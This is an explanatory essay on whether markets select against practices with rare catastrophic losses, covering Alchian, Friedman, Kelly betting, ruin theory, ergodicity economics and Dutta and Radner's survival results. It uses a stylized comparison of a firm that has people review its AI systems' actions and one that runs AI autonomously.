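# Long-run survival versus short-run profit when practices carry rare catastrophic losses

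## What does it mean for markets to select against a risky practice?

Market selection is the process by which some firms and business practices gain capital and market share while others shrink or disappear. Economists have long used the idea to argue that competition eliminates bad decisions, because firms that waste money run short of it and eventually close. A practice here is a repeatable way of doing business that a firm can adopt, drop or copy, such as a maintenance schedule, a lending rule or a procedure for checking work before it goes out.

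The argument is harder to apply to practices that carry rare catastrophic losses. A chemical plant that skimps on maintenance, or a hotel on a hurricane coast that goes without storm insurance, will report better results than its careful competitors almost every year until the explosion or storm happens. Whether competition removes such practices depends on how much damage the loss does and on what has happened to the careful firms by then.

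### Alchian's argument and Friedman's

The economist Armen Alchian gave the selection argument its classic form in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that economists can predict a good deal about firms even when the owners cannot foresee the outcomes of their own decisions, because competition sorts firms by their results, whatever reasoning or luck produced them. Firms survive if they realize positive profits and disappear if they suffer losses.

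In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will soon be, even though no traveler planned anything. An onlooker might credit the travelers on that road with foresight. If the gasoline moves to another road, the traffic pattern changes too, although no traveler has changed course.

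This test is weaker than it may seem. A firm passes if it does better than its actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. The test is also based only on realized profits, so a practice that will eventually cause a great loss passes every year until the loss occurs. Alchian came close to this point when he observed that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to venturesome and lucky people rather than to careful people who gather facts.

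Alchian also denied that "maximize profit" can guide a firm when outcomes are uncertain. Each action has a range of possible outcomes, and these ranges overlap. If one action has a higher average result but a wider spread, with larger possible profits and losses, Alchian considered it nonsense to ask whether that action or the one with the lower average and narrower spread is the maximum. A firm can only ask which range of outcomes it prefers, and it needs some further standard to decide. The choice between a risky practice and a careful one is often of this kind.

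Long survival is weaker evidence of skill than people tend to assume. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Suppose two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss falls back level with the other. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years, even though the game involves no skill. So a century in business is no evidence of good judgment unless we know how many firms started out, and how large, risky and frequent their bets were. The same caution applies to a long record without a catastrophe under a risky practice.

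Three years after Alchian's paper, Milton Friedman put selection to a different use, answering critics who complained that real businesspeople do not make the calculations that economic theory attributes to them. In an essay on method, he argued that firms nevertheless behave as if they were maximizing their expected returns, meaning the probability-weighted average of the possible returns in one period. He reasoned that firms that happen to act this way prosper and expand, whatever their actual habits of thought, while the others lose resources. Natural selection therefore "helps to validate the hypothesis" (Friedman, quoted in Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*).

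Vromen (2011), in *Allusions to Evolution*, points out that Alchian used selection to warn economists against overconfidence in the maximizing assumption, whereas Friedman used it to restore their confidence. The two arguments differ partly over which behaviors are available for selection. As Blume and Easley note, selection can work only on behavior that some firm already exhibits, so if no firm maximizes profit, no maximizer can win. The economist Stephen Enke tried to resolve this part of the difference in 1951, arguing that where competition is intense, only firms that have come close to the best possible decisions, by luck or by skill, will earn enough to stay in business.

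Enke's repair does not help much with rare catastrophes, because an expected return averages over all possible outcomes, while a firm experiences only one sequence of years. The firm with the highest expected return in its industry can still go bankrupt within a year, while one with a poor expected return does well for decades. Later formal tests of the selection argument depend largely on this difference between what is profitable on average and what survives. For practices with rare losses, Alchian's version seems the better starting point, since it ties survival to the results firms actually get.

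Neither version explains much about how losses push a firm out. Blume and Easley describe two routes in the later literature. In the first, a firm that finances itself from retained earnings, the profits it keeps and reinvests, eventually uses them up if it keeps losing money. In the second, lenders and investors refuse to supply new capital and perhaps withdraw what they have already put in. Both routes remove a firm only after the losses arrive. Until then, they favor the risky practice, because its good years leave the firm with more to reinvest and probably make it easier to raise money outside.

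### How practices persist, spread and give way

Alchian and Friedman wrote mainly about firms. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, shifted attention to what firms do repeatedly. The book grew partly out of Winter's doctoral dissertation, which critically examined Friedman's claim. Winter recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that Friedman's conclusion, in simple models of an evolving industry, depended on several assumptions he had never mentioned.

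Another source was direct observation of companies by researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. They found that large firms did not work out the best price, output or mix of inputs afresh each time. Employees followed standard operating procedures and solved problems locally as they came up. Nelson and Winter called these patterns "routines". *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics* (Nelson and Winter, 2002) describes the behavior of firms as governed by skills and routines shaped by learning and selection.

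A routine can outlast the decision that created it. Winter thinks it can be quite sensible for profit-seeking managers to leave daily operations on automatic pilot most of the time, because they have other things to do. The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen add that a routine is a capacity, which exists even when nobody is using it. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen 2004) gives the example of a company that closes for the weekend. Its routines are still there on Monday, in the interlocking habits of its employees. When an employee leaves, the replacement learns that person's part in the routine.

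Routines also spread as employees carry them to new jobs, consultants sell them, and growing firms reproduce them in new plants. Sometimes a government or an employers' association imposes them on everyone. Hodgson and Knudsen think copying is probably harder for organizations than for people, because people have had millions of years to evolve a capacity for imitation, while complex organizations are very recent and may be poor at telling which of another firm's rules matter. Firms still copy one another. Alchian had already explained that nobody can identify the best course of action, so managers adopt whatever the successful firms have in common. Many respectable conventions, such as the customary markup or the accepted operating ratio, may have begun this way.

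This kind of copying is hazardous when a practice carries rare losses, because the imitator sees only the results so far, not the odds behind them. Judgments made afterwards are not much more reliable, because people who took the same gamble may be judged differently depending on how it turned out. As Alchian put it, people who depart from the rules and succeed "become" innovators, while those who fail "become" reckless violators of tried-and-true rules.

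A practice can decline because the firms that use it shrink or fail, because managers replace it with something they think works better, or because people stop using it until nobody remembers how it worked. Nelson and Winter compared routines to genes, and routines do persist and get copied as genes do. But a firm can more or less exchange its practices for another firm's partway through its life, which an animal cannot do with its genes.

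### The firm, the practice and the manager

The statement that markets select against a risky practice is therefore ambiguous. It could refer to the firms that use the practice, the practice itself, or the managers who choose it, and the outcomes for each can be quite different.

Hodgson and Knudsen distinguish a firm from its practices. The firm deals with customers, creditors and competitors as a single unit, and how it fares with them affects which routines become more common. Hodgson and Knudsen expect most of a firm's own routines to disappear if it goes bankrupt, because the people whose habits sustained them disperse. However, a takeover can carry a team and its methods into another company, although research on mergers suggests that they seldom survive intact. Some bankrupt firms also reopen the next day under a new legal name, with the same staff and structure.

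The more important exception is copying. If nineteen competitors adopt a firm's risky practice before the firm goes bankrupt, the bankruptcy reduces the number of users from twenty to nineteen, and the practice is still far more common than when the firm invented it. Evidence that reckless firms fail is therefore not enough to show that recklessness becomes rarer, which would also require counting the firms that use the practice.

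A firm may also drop a practice after a bad loss and stay in business, so a practice can lose users even when no firm fails. Hodgson and Knudsen stress that this internal selection depends on how efficient managers believe their methods are, instead of on a test in the market. Managers can be wrong in either direction. For example, cutting safety checks can look like an obvious saving when the checks have caught nothing for ten years.

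The mix of practices can also change without any manager changing anything. Alchian imagines that wages rise and every businessman insists he has not adjusted the size of his workforce. Even if they are all telling the truth, firms that use little labor have a cost advantage and survive more often, so the average firm in the industry ends up using less labor than before.

Selection among managers needs separate treatment from selection among firms because managers succeed or fail through hiring, promotion, pay and dismissal, which work on a different timescale from the firm's success or failure. A manager can introduce a risky method, collect several years of good results and take the method to a competitor before anything goes wrong. The eventual loss then falls on the old firm and on whoever holds the job at the time. A board may also dismiss a manager after a disaster but keep the method,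 in which case selection has acted only on the manager.

### A supervised firm and an autonomous firm

In a simple example, two firms in the same business use AI systems for much of their work. The supervised firm pays people to review the systems' consequential actions before they take effect, and its capital grows 4% every year. The other firm relies on autonomous AI operation, which means letting AI systems take consequential actions without a person approving each one. It saves the cost of review, and its capital grows 10% in an ordinary year.

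Each year, however, the autonomous firm has a 2% probability of a severe failure. This yearly probability is the hazard. The severity, *s*, is the share of the firm's capital that the failure destroys, so in a failure year the firm's capital is multiplied by 1 − *s*. A firm with $100 million would have $70 million left if the severity were 0.3, and nothing if it were 1.

The autonomous firm's expected growth factor for one year is

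0.98 × 1.10 + 0.02 × (1 − *s*) = 1.098 − 0.02*s*.

Its expected return therefore lies between 9.8%, if failures cost nothing, and 7.8%, if every failure destroys the whole firm. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the supervised firm's 4%, so the autonomous firm ranks higher by expected return however severe its failures are. But capital that a firm reinvests year after year grows at a different kind of average, the long-run growth rate, which can change the ranking, as the next section shows.

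A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss, so called because the loss lies at the far end, or tail, of the range of possible outcomes. The risk is hidden when ordinary results do not show it. With a constant 2% chance of failure each year, failures come once in fifty years on average, and in an ordinary year the autonomous firm's accounts look the same as those of a company that has found a safe way to grow 10%.

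The two firms can leave the market in different ways. Ruin is a loss after which a firm cannot continue. A severity of 1 always means ruin, but a smaller one may be enough, for instance if a firm loses 60% of its capital and its lenders then refuse to renew their loans. Displacement occurs when a firm loses so much market share to faster-growing rivals that it leaves the market or abandons its practice. The supervised firm can be driven out this way even though it never has a failure year and makes money throughout. Or its managers may stop paying for review to keep up, in which case the firm survives but the careful practice disappears.

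The numbers are illustrative and don't describe real companies. The example also assumes that the hazard never changes, that neither firm copies the other or raises outside money, and that a failure at the autonomous firm harms nobody else. Later sections use these numbers in calculations and relax some of these assumptions.

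## Why can a higher average return lead to slower growth or ruin?

The autonomous firm has a higher expected return than the supervised one, however severe its failures are. But expected return is an average over possible outcomes, and it doesn't show how reinvested capital grows, because each year's return multiplies what the previous year left. Suppose a firm gains 50% one year and loses 40% the next. Its average return is 5% a year, yet $100 becomes $150 and then $90.

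Writing out the multiplication shows which average matters for reinvested capital. If a firm starts with capital C₀ and its growth factors in successive years are R₁, R₂ and so on up to R_T, then

C_T = C₀ × R₁ × R₂ × … × R_T.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by the number of years gives

(1/T) × ln(C_T / C₀) = (ln R₁ + ln R₂ + … + ln R_T) / T.

The right-hand side is an ordinary average. If the years are independent and have the same odds, then by the law of large numbers this average gets closer and closer to the expected value of ln R as the years add up. That expected value is the long-run growth rate, *g*. A small *g* is close to the fractional growth per year, so a *g* of 0.02 means growth of about 2% a year.

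Suppose a firm's capital either rises 50% or falls 40% each year, with equal probability. Then *g* is about −0.053, and capital shrinks by roughly 5% a year in the long run, even though expected capital grows by 5% a year. After 100 years, expected capital is about 131 times the starting amount, but the firm has only about a 14% chance of having more than it started with. A few very lucky histories account for nearly all of the expected amount.

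### Kelly's bet

John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, based a rule for sizing bets on this calculation. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he imagined a gambler who learns baseball results over a private wire before the bookmakers do. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything each time. If it is sometimes wrong, betting everything still maximizes expected capital, but the gambler will eventually go broke with probability one.

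Kelly therefore looked at a gambler who stakes a fixed fraction *f* of current capital on every bet. At even money, a win multiplies capital by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. With a probability *p* of winning, the growth rate is

g = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives *p*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), so the best stake is *f* = 2*p* − 1. With a 60% chance of winning, the best stake is 20% of capital. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* also works through this case.

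| Stake | Expected gain per bet | Long-run growth rate per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.015 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.020 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.002 |
| 100% | 20% | minus infinity |

Raising the stake from 20% to 40% doubles the expected gain but eliminates the growth. The expected gain rises in proportion to the stake, but the amount by which fluctuations reduce growth rises roughly with the square of the stake. For moderate stakes in this game, the growth rate *g* is close to 0.2*f* − *f*²/2, where *f* is the fraction staked. This gives about 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02 at a 20% stake and 0.08 − 0.08 = 0 at a 40% stake.

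Kelly stressed that his gambler uses logarithms because they add up over repeated bets, a reason that has "nothing to do with" how much he values money. The rule requires that the gambler can reinvest profits and vary the amount at risk. In Kelly's example, a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week, but not reinvest his winnings, should maximize his expected gain instead.

Kelly had compared his rule only with other fixed stakes. Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), compared it with strategies that may change after every result. He proved that, for a large enough target sum, the growth-optimal strategy needs fewer bets on average to reach it than any strategy that is not equivalent to it. He also showed that if another strategy's total shortfall in growth increases without limit, the ratio of its capital to the growth-optimal strategy's falls to zero.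 Breiman credits Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing that there is a critical stake, below which capital grows without limit and above which it shrinks toward zero. In the 60% game, this stake is about 39% of capital.

These results apply to the very long run. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* shows that, at any date, the expected ratio of a rival's capital to the Kelly bettor's is at most one. A rival could still have a 95% chance of being 5% ahead and a 5% chance of being bankrupt, much like a firm with a hidden tail risk.

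### How severe must a failure be?

For the autonomous firm, the long-run growth rate is

g = 0.98 × ln 1.10 + 0.02 × ln(1 − s),

where *s* is the severity. The supervised firm's rate is ln 1.04, or about 0.039.

| Severity | Autonomous firm's expected return | Autonomous firm's long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.8% | 0.080 |
| 80% | 8.2% | 0.061 |
| 90% | 8.0% | 0.047 |
| 95% | 7.9% | 0.033 |
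| 99% | 7.8% | 0.001 |
| 100% | 7.8% | minus infinity |

The two growth rates are equal at a severity of about 93%. The figure is so high because the autonomous firm's advantage compounds between failures. Over the 49 ordinary years in a typical fifty, its capital grows about 15.6 times as much as its rival's. If it fails in the fiftieth year, it ends up behind only if the failure leaves it with less than 6.7% of its capital. A failure that destroys half the company lowers its long-run growth rate by only 0.014, against an advantage of about 0.054 from the ordinary years.

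At these numbers, a rare loss has to be nearly fatal before it reverses the ranking. With a 1% yearly chance of failure, the loss must exceed 99%. More frequent failures can reverse the ranking with much smaller losses, about 64% at a 5% yearly chance and about 37% at a 10% chance.

The threshold is less extreme for some firms than it looks, because severity is measured against the firm's own capital. A company that has borrowed nine dollars for every dollar of its own loses 93% of its capital when its assets fall by 9.3%. A much smaller loss may be enough to reverse the ranking, since a firm can be ruined before its capital runs out. Nielsen (2013), in *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule*, studied the same problem for hedge-fund traders, who typically lose their jobs after losing around 25% in a year. If reaching the stop-loss level ends trading permanently, the growth-optimal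 trader treats only the capital above that level as available to risk. By the same reasoning, a firm that could not survive losing 60% of its capital should count only that 60% as available to risk.

A firm could also adopt the practice in only part of its business. Suppose a failure has a severity of 95% but damages only the capital in the autonomous part, and the firm rebalances every year. Under Kelly's method, the firm then puts about 68% of its capital there and the rest under supervision, for a growth rate of 0.056, which is higher than either firm achieves. In practice, a firm may not be able to contain a severe failure this way, and it probably could not contain damage to its reputation.

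An option with faster long-run growth can also take a very long time to pull ahead. At 95% severity, the supervised firm grows faster and will eventually lead for good, but after a thousand years the autonomous firm would still have about a 38% chance of being ahead. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reports the same problem for growth-maximizing strategies in general, and describes many business ventures as typical of the risky cases with long waits.

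### Practical limits of Kelly's rule

*On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) examines a bet rather like the autonomous firm's position. The bet gains 15% with probability 95% and loses 95% with probability 5%. Its expected return is 9.5%, but staking everything gives a growth rate of −0.017.

A common shortcut for applying Kelly's rule approximates the logarithm using only the average return and the average squared return. For this bet, it gives an optimal stake of 143% of capital, so a bettor who cannot borrow stakes everything, which is the worst choice between 0 and 100%. The actual optimum is about 67%, with a growth rate of 0.040. The shortcut fails because it approximates the logarithm for a 95% loss as −1.4, when the correct value is −3.0. Methods that summarize risk by its variance may make the same error wherever the main danger is one very large loss.

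In one example from Hsieh and Barmish, even a bettor who stakes the correct amount should expect the largest fall from a peak to be about 90%. Keeping that expected fall to 20% means staking only about a tenth of capital. In another of their examples, a coin wins 99% of the time at even money, and Kelly's rule stakes 98% of capital on each toss. Over 252 tosses there is a 92% chance of at least one loss, and each loss takes 98% of the bettor's capital at the time.

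Kelly's rule also requires the true odds, which bettors rarely know. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, 2021) tested betting rules on horse racing, basketball and soccer, and found that the formal rules needed additional risk controls. An adaptive form of "fractional Kelly", in which the bettor stakes only part of what the rule recommends, worked well across a wide range of settings.

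Rare losses make the estimation problem worse because past results often don't include them. *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner, 2017) considers a bet that usually doubles the stake but has a tiny chance of losing a hundred times the stake. Kelly's rule never allows more than 1% of capital on it, however small that chance is. If the chance is one in a thousand, fifty past results have about a 95% probability of including no loss, and a bettor relying on such a record would stake everything. The paper treats the 1% cap as too cautious, but for a bettor who has to survive the loss, staking everything after fifty good results seems to be the larger mistake.

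### Ruin when a firm does not reinvest everything

Many firms pay most of their profits to their owners and add a roughly fixed amount to their reserves each year. Their capital therefore grows by addition, not by compounding as in Kelly's setting. Actuaries developed ruin theory for this kind of problem, to work out how much capital an insurer needs.

In the simplest model, capital starts at *u*, rises on average by a drift of μ dollars a year, and fluctuates continuously around that trend with a yearly variance of σ². Mathematicians call this process Brownian motion with drift. If μ is positive, the probability that capital ever reaches zero is

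exp(−2μu / σ²).

The probability of ruin falls exponentially with starting capital because a firm that loses 2*u* must first lose *u* and then lose *u* again, so doubling the capital squares the probability. The constant in the exponent is the rate *r* at which the expected value of exp(−*r* × capital) stays the same over time. The drift lowers that value in proportion to *r*μ and the fluctuations raise it in proportion to *r*²σ²/2, so the two balance when *r* = 2μ/σ². The probability of ruin is always above zero, so even a profitable firm can be ruined, and most of the danger comes early, before it has built up reserves.

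Continuous fluctuations are a poor description of an explosion or a major lawsuit. The Cramér-Lundberg model, named after the Swedish actuaries Filip Lundberg and Harald Cramér, instead gives the firm a steady income of *c* a year and sudden losses of random size *X*, which arrive at an average rate of λ a year. If income exceeds average losses, the probability of ruin is at most

exp(−R × u),

where *R* is the positive solution of λ × (E[exp(RX)] − 1) = cR, and E stands for the expected value. The idea is the same as before, but the result is only an upper bound, because a sudden loss can carry capital well past zero instead of stopping there.

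Suppose a firm with $100 million in capital retains $2 million a year before accidents. Accidents happen once in fifty years on average, and their costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $50 million. The expected accident cost is $1 million a year, so the firm gains $1 million a year on average. Here *R* is 0.01 per million dollars, and the bound on the probability of ruin is about 37%. An exact formula for exponential losses gives 18%, and the Brownian formula, with the same average and variance, gives 14%.

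That difference grows with the firm's capital. At $300 million, the Brownian formula gives a ruin probability of 0.25%, while the exact answer is 2.5%, ten times as high. A risk manager who relied on the formula would think the firm far safer than it is, even if they knew the average and the variance perfectly.

The Cramér-Lundberg bound holds only if the probability of very large losses falls at least exponentially with their size. Otherwise, *R* does not exist and extra capital gives much less protection. In this model, a firm that pays out all reserves above a fixed ceiling is certain to be ruined eventually, because its reserves never grow large enough to escape the danger.

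### Samuelson's objection

Whether an owner should want the highest growth rate is a separate question. The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that most people should not. He opens *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979) by conceding that, over many plays, someone who maximizes growth will almost certainly beat someone who, like Samuelson, bets according to his own taste for risk, but he did not see this as a reason to change how he bet.

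Economists describe such tastes with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth. A person then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Maximizing growth is the same as maximizing expected utility only if utility is the logarithm of wealth. An owner who cares only about expected capital would choose the autonomous firm at every severity. An owner with the more cautious utility function −1/wealth would reject it at severities above about 72%, below the 93% at which the growth rates cross.

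In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) defends Kelly's rule but accepts Samuelson's theoretical points. He reports a thousand simulations of 700 successive bets, each bet with an expected profit of 14%. Kelly bettors who started with $1,000 finished with a median of $17,269, but 13% finished without a profit, and the unluckiest had $18 left. Halving the stakes reduced the median to $8,043 and the share without a profit to about 5%. Ziemba also quotes Harry Markowitz, who thought it reasonable to say that the faster-growing portfolio "does better" in the long run, because after some point it stays ahead forever, but who did not think this obliged anyone with a finite life to buy it.

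*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) explains why expected utility and long-run growth diverge so persistently. It considers an investor with a long horizon and a standard utility function. The paper shows that, except in special cases such as logarithmic utility, expected utility comes to depend on a single mix of good and bad years that almost certainly will not happen. This mix is better than the typical one for moderately risk-averse investors and worse for more risk-averse investors. The autonomous firm is an example of the better-than-typical case if every failure is fatal. Its expected capital after 200 years is enormous, but all of it comes from histories without a single failure, which have a probability of less than 2%.

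### The dispute over ergodicity economics

A process is ergodic if its average over time equals its expected value across possible histories. The physicist Ole Peters has argued since about 2011, including in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), that economic theory assumes this equality where it does not hold. One of his standard examples is the coin described above, which gains 50% or loses 40%. The Santa Fe Institute used this example to introduce the textbook that Peters and Alexander Adamou published in June 2025. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Peters and Adamou propose that people maximize the growth of their wealth over time. On this view, logarithmic utility reflects the way wealth multiplies, and explaining it requires no theory of preferences.

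*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents trained with a standard learning algorithm to maximize expected reward in a version of the coin game. The agents learned to bet less than the full amount, but still finished with less than they started with.

Peters's critics object mostly to his claims about economics. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that expected utility theory concerns choices between probability distributions, including choices people make only once, and needs no assumption about averages over time. In their counterexample, someone with $10,000 chooses between two processes that each run for three rounds. The first divides wealth by 1,000 in each round, leaving less than half a cent. The second multiplies wealth by ten in each round, but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of losing all but an almost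 unimaginably small fraction of it. The first process has the higher growth rate, although practically everyone would prefer the second, which gives a better than 99.9% chance of $10 million.

If a firm has a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of total ruin, its long-run growth rate is minus infinity, which ranks it below a firm that shrinks by 10% every year. That ranking is correct over an endless future, but it is absurd over the next century because the first firm will almost certainly avoid ruin for that long. When a failure can be fatal, the growth rate should therefore be given with a time horizon.

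The experimental evidence is also disputed. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), Meder and colleagues found that people behaved as if they had roughly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth, and roughly linear utility when gambles added to it. Doctor and colleagues, who examined an early version, objected that the analysis treated each choice as if it paid out by itself, although participants made 312 choices and received only the combined result of ten randomly drawn rounds.

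Toda (2023) goes further in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*. He works out how an investor should divide money between a safe asset and a risky one, and shows that Peters's advice matches that of expected utility theory for an investor with logarithmic utility. He argues that the approach adds almost nothing to Kelly and makes few testable predictions. Toda is right that the program's central calculation is old, but it is also correct, so "pseudoscience" seems too strong.

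Market selection doesn't depend on who is right in this argument. It concerns who ends up with the capital, regardless of what anyone ought to want, and Samuelson had already conceded the main point on that question. If two owners reinvest everything at constant odds, the one with the higher growth rate will eventually hold almost all of their combined capital, even if the other's choice was sensible by their own standards. Expected returns become relevant again for the total capital of many firms that fail independently. But requiring both owners to reinvest everything is a strong condition. At 50% severity, the autonomous firm's growth rate is about twice the supervised firm's, but if its owners take out 5% of its capital each year, its growth rate drops to 0.028 and the supervised firm overtakes it.

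## Do markets keep the firms that maximize profit or the firms that survive?

How much money owners take out of a firm can matter as much for its survival as the practices it uses. The economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner modeled this decision in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999) and reached nearly the opposite of Friedman's conclusion. They proved that a profit-maximizing firm in the model is certain to fail eventually, while some firms that earn less for their owners may survive forever.

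### Why the profit maximizer fails

In the model, a firm's earnings average μ dollars a year and fluctuate continuously with a yearly variance of σ², as in the Brownian model of ruin. Earnings add to the firm's capital, and the entrepreneur can pay out any part of it at any time. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero.

Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected total of all future payouts, discounted at the interest rate *r*. They considered using total earnings instead, but an entrepreneur who maximized earnings would never pay anything out, so investors would never receive a return.

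Let V(u) be the largest profit a firm can achieve from a starting capital of *u*. Keeping one more dollar in the firm raises its value by V′(u), while paying it out is worth one dollar, so a profit-maximizing entrepreneur keeps the dollar as long as V′(u) is above 1. V′(u) is high when the firm is close to bankruptcy, because an extra dollar helps it survive, and falls to 1 at some finite reserve, *b*. The firm therefore pays out nothing while its capital is below *b*, and pays out any capital above *b*.

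Below *b*, the value of the firm satisfies

(σ²/2) × V″ + μ × V′ = r × V.

The left-hand side is the expected yearly rise in the firm's value, and the right-hand side is the interest investors could earn elsewhere on the same amount. At *b*, V′ = 1 and V″ = 0, so the firm is worth μ/r.

Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the interest rate is 5%. The best reserve is then about $84 million, and a firm with that reserve is worth $200 million. As in the earlier ruin models, a run of losses is certain to ruin a firm with a capped reserve eventually. For this firm, that takes about 121 years on average.

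A firm that instead pays out a fixed amount *w* each year, smaller than its average earnings, lets its reserve grow without limit. Its probability of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(μ − w)u / σ²),

which is the earlier ruin formula with payouts subtracted from the drift. The table compares the policies for a firm that starts with $84 million.

| Payout policy | Expected payouts, discounted to the present | Probability of never failing |
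|---|---|---|
| Everything above $84 million | $200 million | 0% |
| $9 million a year | $142 million | 34% |
| $8 million a year | $134 million | 57% |
| $5 million a year | $94 million | 88% |

Dutta and Radner also let the entrepreneur choose how risky the business is. When capital is near zero, the profit maximizer picks the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, as would someone who cared only about survival. When the reserve is full, it picks the highest average earnings, whatever the variance. A risky practice would therefore appeal to this firm most when it has plenty of capital.

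Caring only about survival doesn't always make a firm careful. Majumdar and Radner (1991) found that an investor who maximizes the probability of survival may seek risk when their fortune is below a critical level. A firm whose safe business can't cover its fixed costs might be in this position.

### How the survivors find investors

Dutta and Radner show that, except in a special case, investors who want the highest return will still fund some firms that hold money back. Firms differ in productivity, and the market return settles where the supply of money meets the demand for it. The least productive firms that get funding have to maximize profit to offer that return, but more productive firms can offer it while holding some money back.

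In the example, the firm that pays out $8 million a year offers about $1.60 in discounted payouts per dollar invested, if the entrepreneur keeps nothing. The profit maximizer could offer about $2.40. If the market requires $1.50, both can raise the money. In Dutta and Radner's own example, the entrepreneur pays investors what they would get from a profit maximizer but leaves the entrepreneur's share in the firm. The investors lose nothing, and the firm gains a chance of surviving forever.

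The special case arises when enough profit-maximizing firms share the highest productivity to absorb all the available money. Investors then fund no other firms, and every firm they fund eventually fails. Dutta and Radner argue that this requires competitors to copy the best technology instantly and without limit. If copying takes any time, some slack remains.

The result holds even if new firms keep entering. Suppose that each year brings ten new profit maximizers and one firm that will never fail. If profit maximizers last 121 years on average, their number levels off at about 1,210, where yearly failures match arrivals. The number of permanent firms keeps rising by one a year, so the share of profit maximizers falls toward zero, although they would remain the majority for about 1,200 years.

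This result is about the number of firms, not the capital they hold. Dutta and Radner mention a related model of competition in which firms that pursue survival become the large majority, while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. Most firms in a market could therefore be cautious even though the profit maximizers do most of the business.

### Refinancing, scale and sudden losses

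The weakest part of the argument seems to be the assumption that investors let a productive firm die. In the example, anyone who put $84 million into the failed firm would own a business worth $200 million. Abandoning it makes sense only if refinancing costs more than the $116 million difference. Dutta and Radner accept that a firm might refinance after every crisis, but point out that if the costs rise each time, investors will eventually prefer to scrap it. They add that investors who can't observe an entrepreneur's ability or actions may replace the entrepreneur after enough losses. That is plausible, but the firm could survive under a new manager.

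The result also depends on decreasing returns to scale, meaning that each additional dollar of capital earns less than the one before. Otherwise the reserve *b* may not exist. In the two-firm example, the autonomous firm has an expected return of at least 7.8% on any amount of capital. With an interest rate of 5%, an owner maximizing expected discounted payouts would always want to postpone them, so the maximum profit would be infinite. Dutta and Radner's theorem therefore applies to firms that run out of good uses for their money. *Profit Maximization with Bankruptcy and Variable Scale* (Radner 1996) gives conditions under which profit maximization still makes bankruptcy certain when a firm can change its size.

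For practices with rare catastrophic losses, the model's most important assumption is that capital moves continuously. A firm therefore always runs low on reserves before it runs out, so it has time to stop paying out and switch to safer business. A sudden catastrophe comes without that warning. A large reserve still helps if the loss has a limited dollar size. But if a failure destroys a fixed share of the firm's capital, saving more does not make the loss less severe, and if that share is 100%, the firm loses the whole reserve. The firm can then improve its odds of survival only by lowering the hazard or giving up the practice.

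The model leaves out the risk that hoarding idle cash makes a firm an attractive takeover target. Dutta and Radner think the threat of a takeover may limit hoarding without eliminating it, because takeovers are expensive and can destroy know-how. Their theorem shows that the firms that survive can differ from the firms that maximize profit, even in a competitive capital market. I don't think it predicts which firms will be around in fifty years.

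### When selection does favor profit maximizers

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley reached a result more favorable to Friedman, using a model without random shocks. They first assume that each firm has one owner, who cannot borrow or invest elsewhere, and that firms grow only by reinvesting their revenue. If two owners are equally patient, the less profitable firm's share of capital falls to zero when the other firm's return is never lower and is repeatedly higher by some minimum proportion.

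A less profitable firm can outgrow a more profitable one if its owner is patient enough, because patience determines how much an owner reinvests. A firm that reinvests 95% of its revenue at a 10% return grows by 4.5% a year, while one that reinvests 90% at a 15% return grows by 3.5%.

However, Friedman's argument fails at its second step, which was supposed to justify treating the whole economy as if it were in the equilibrium described by standard theory. In one example, two firms buy the same input, but one makes mostly good *x* and the other mostly good *y*, and consumers want the two goods together. If the first firm has too much capital, it produces too much *x*, the price of *x* collapses, and the firm suffers a large loss. The second firm then grows too large and suffers the same kind of loss by producing too much *y*. When consumers are unwilling enough to substitute one good for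 the other, these swings never die out and can become chaotic. Both firms maximize profit throughout, but the economy never reaches the efficient mix of goods.

A second example has four firms, two of which are inefficient because the other two could together produce more of both goods from the same input. For some consumer preferences, the two inefficient firms drive both efficient ones out. In Blume and Easley's simulations, an entrepreneur who discovers one of the efficient technologies when only the inefficient firms exist loses everything, even when starting with a third of the market's capital. If the two efficient firms merged, they could divide capital properly between their technologies, and the inefficient firms would disappear.

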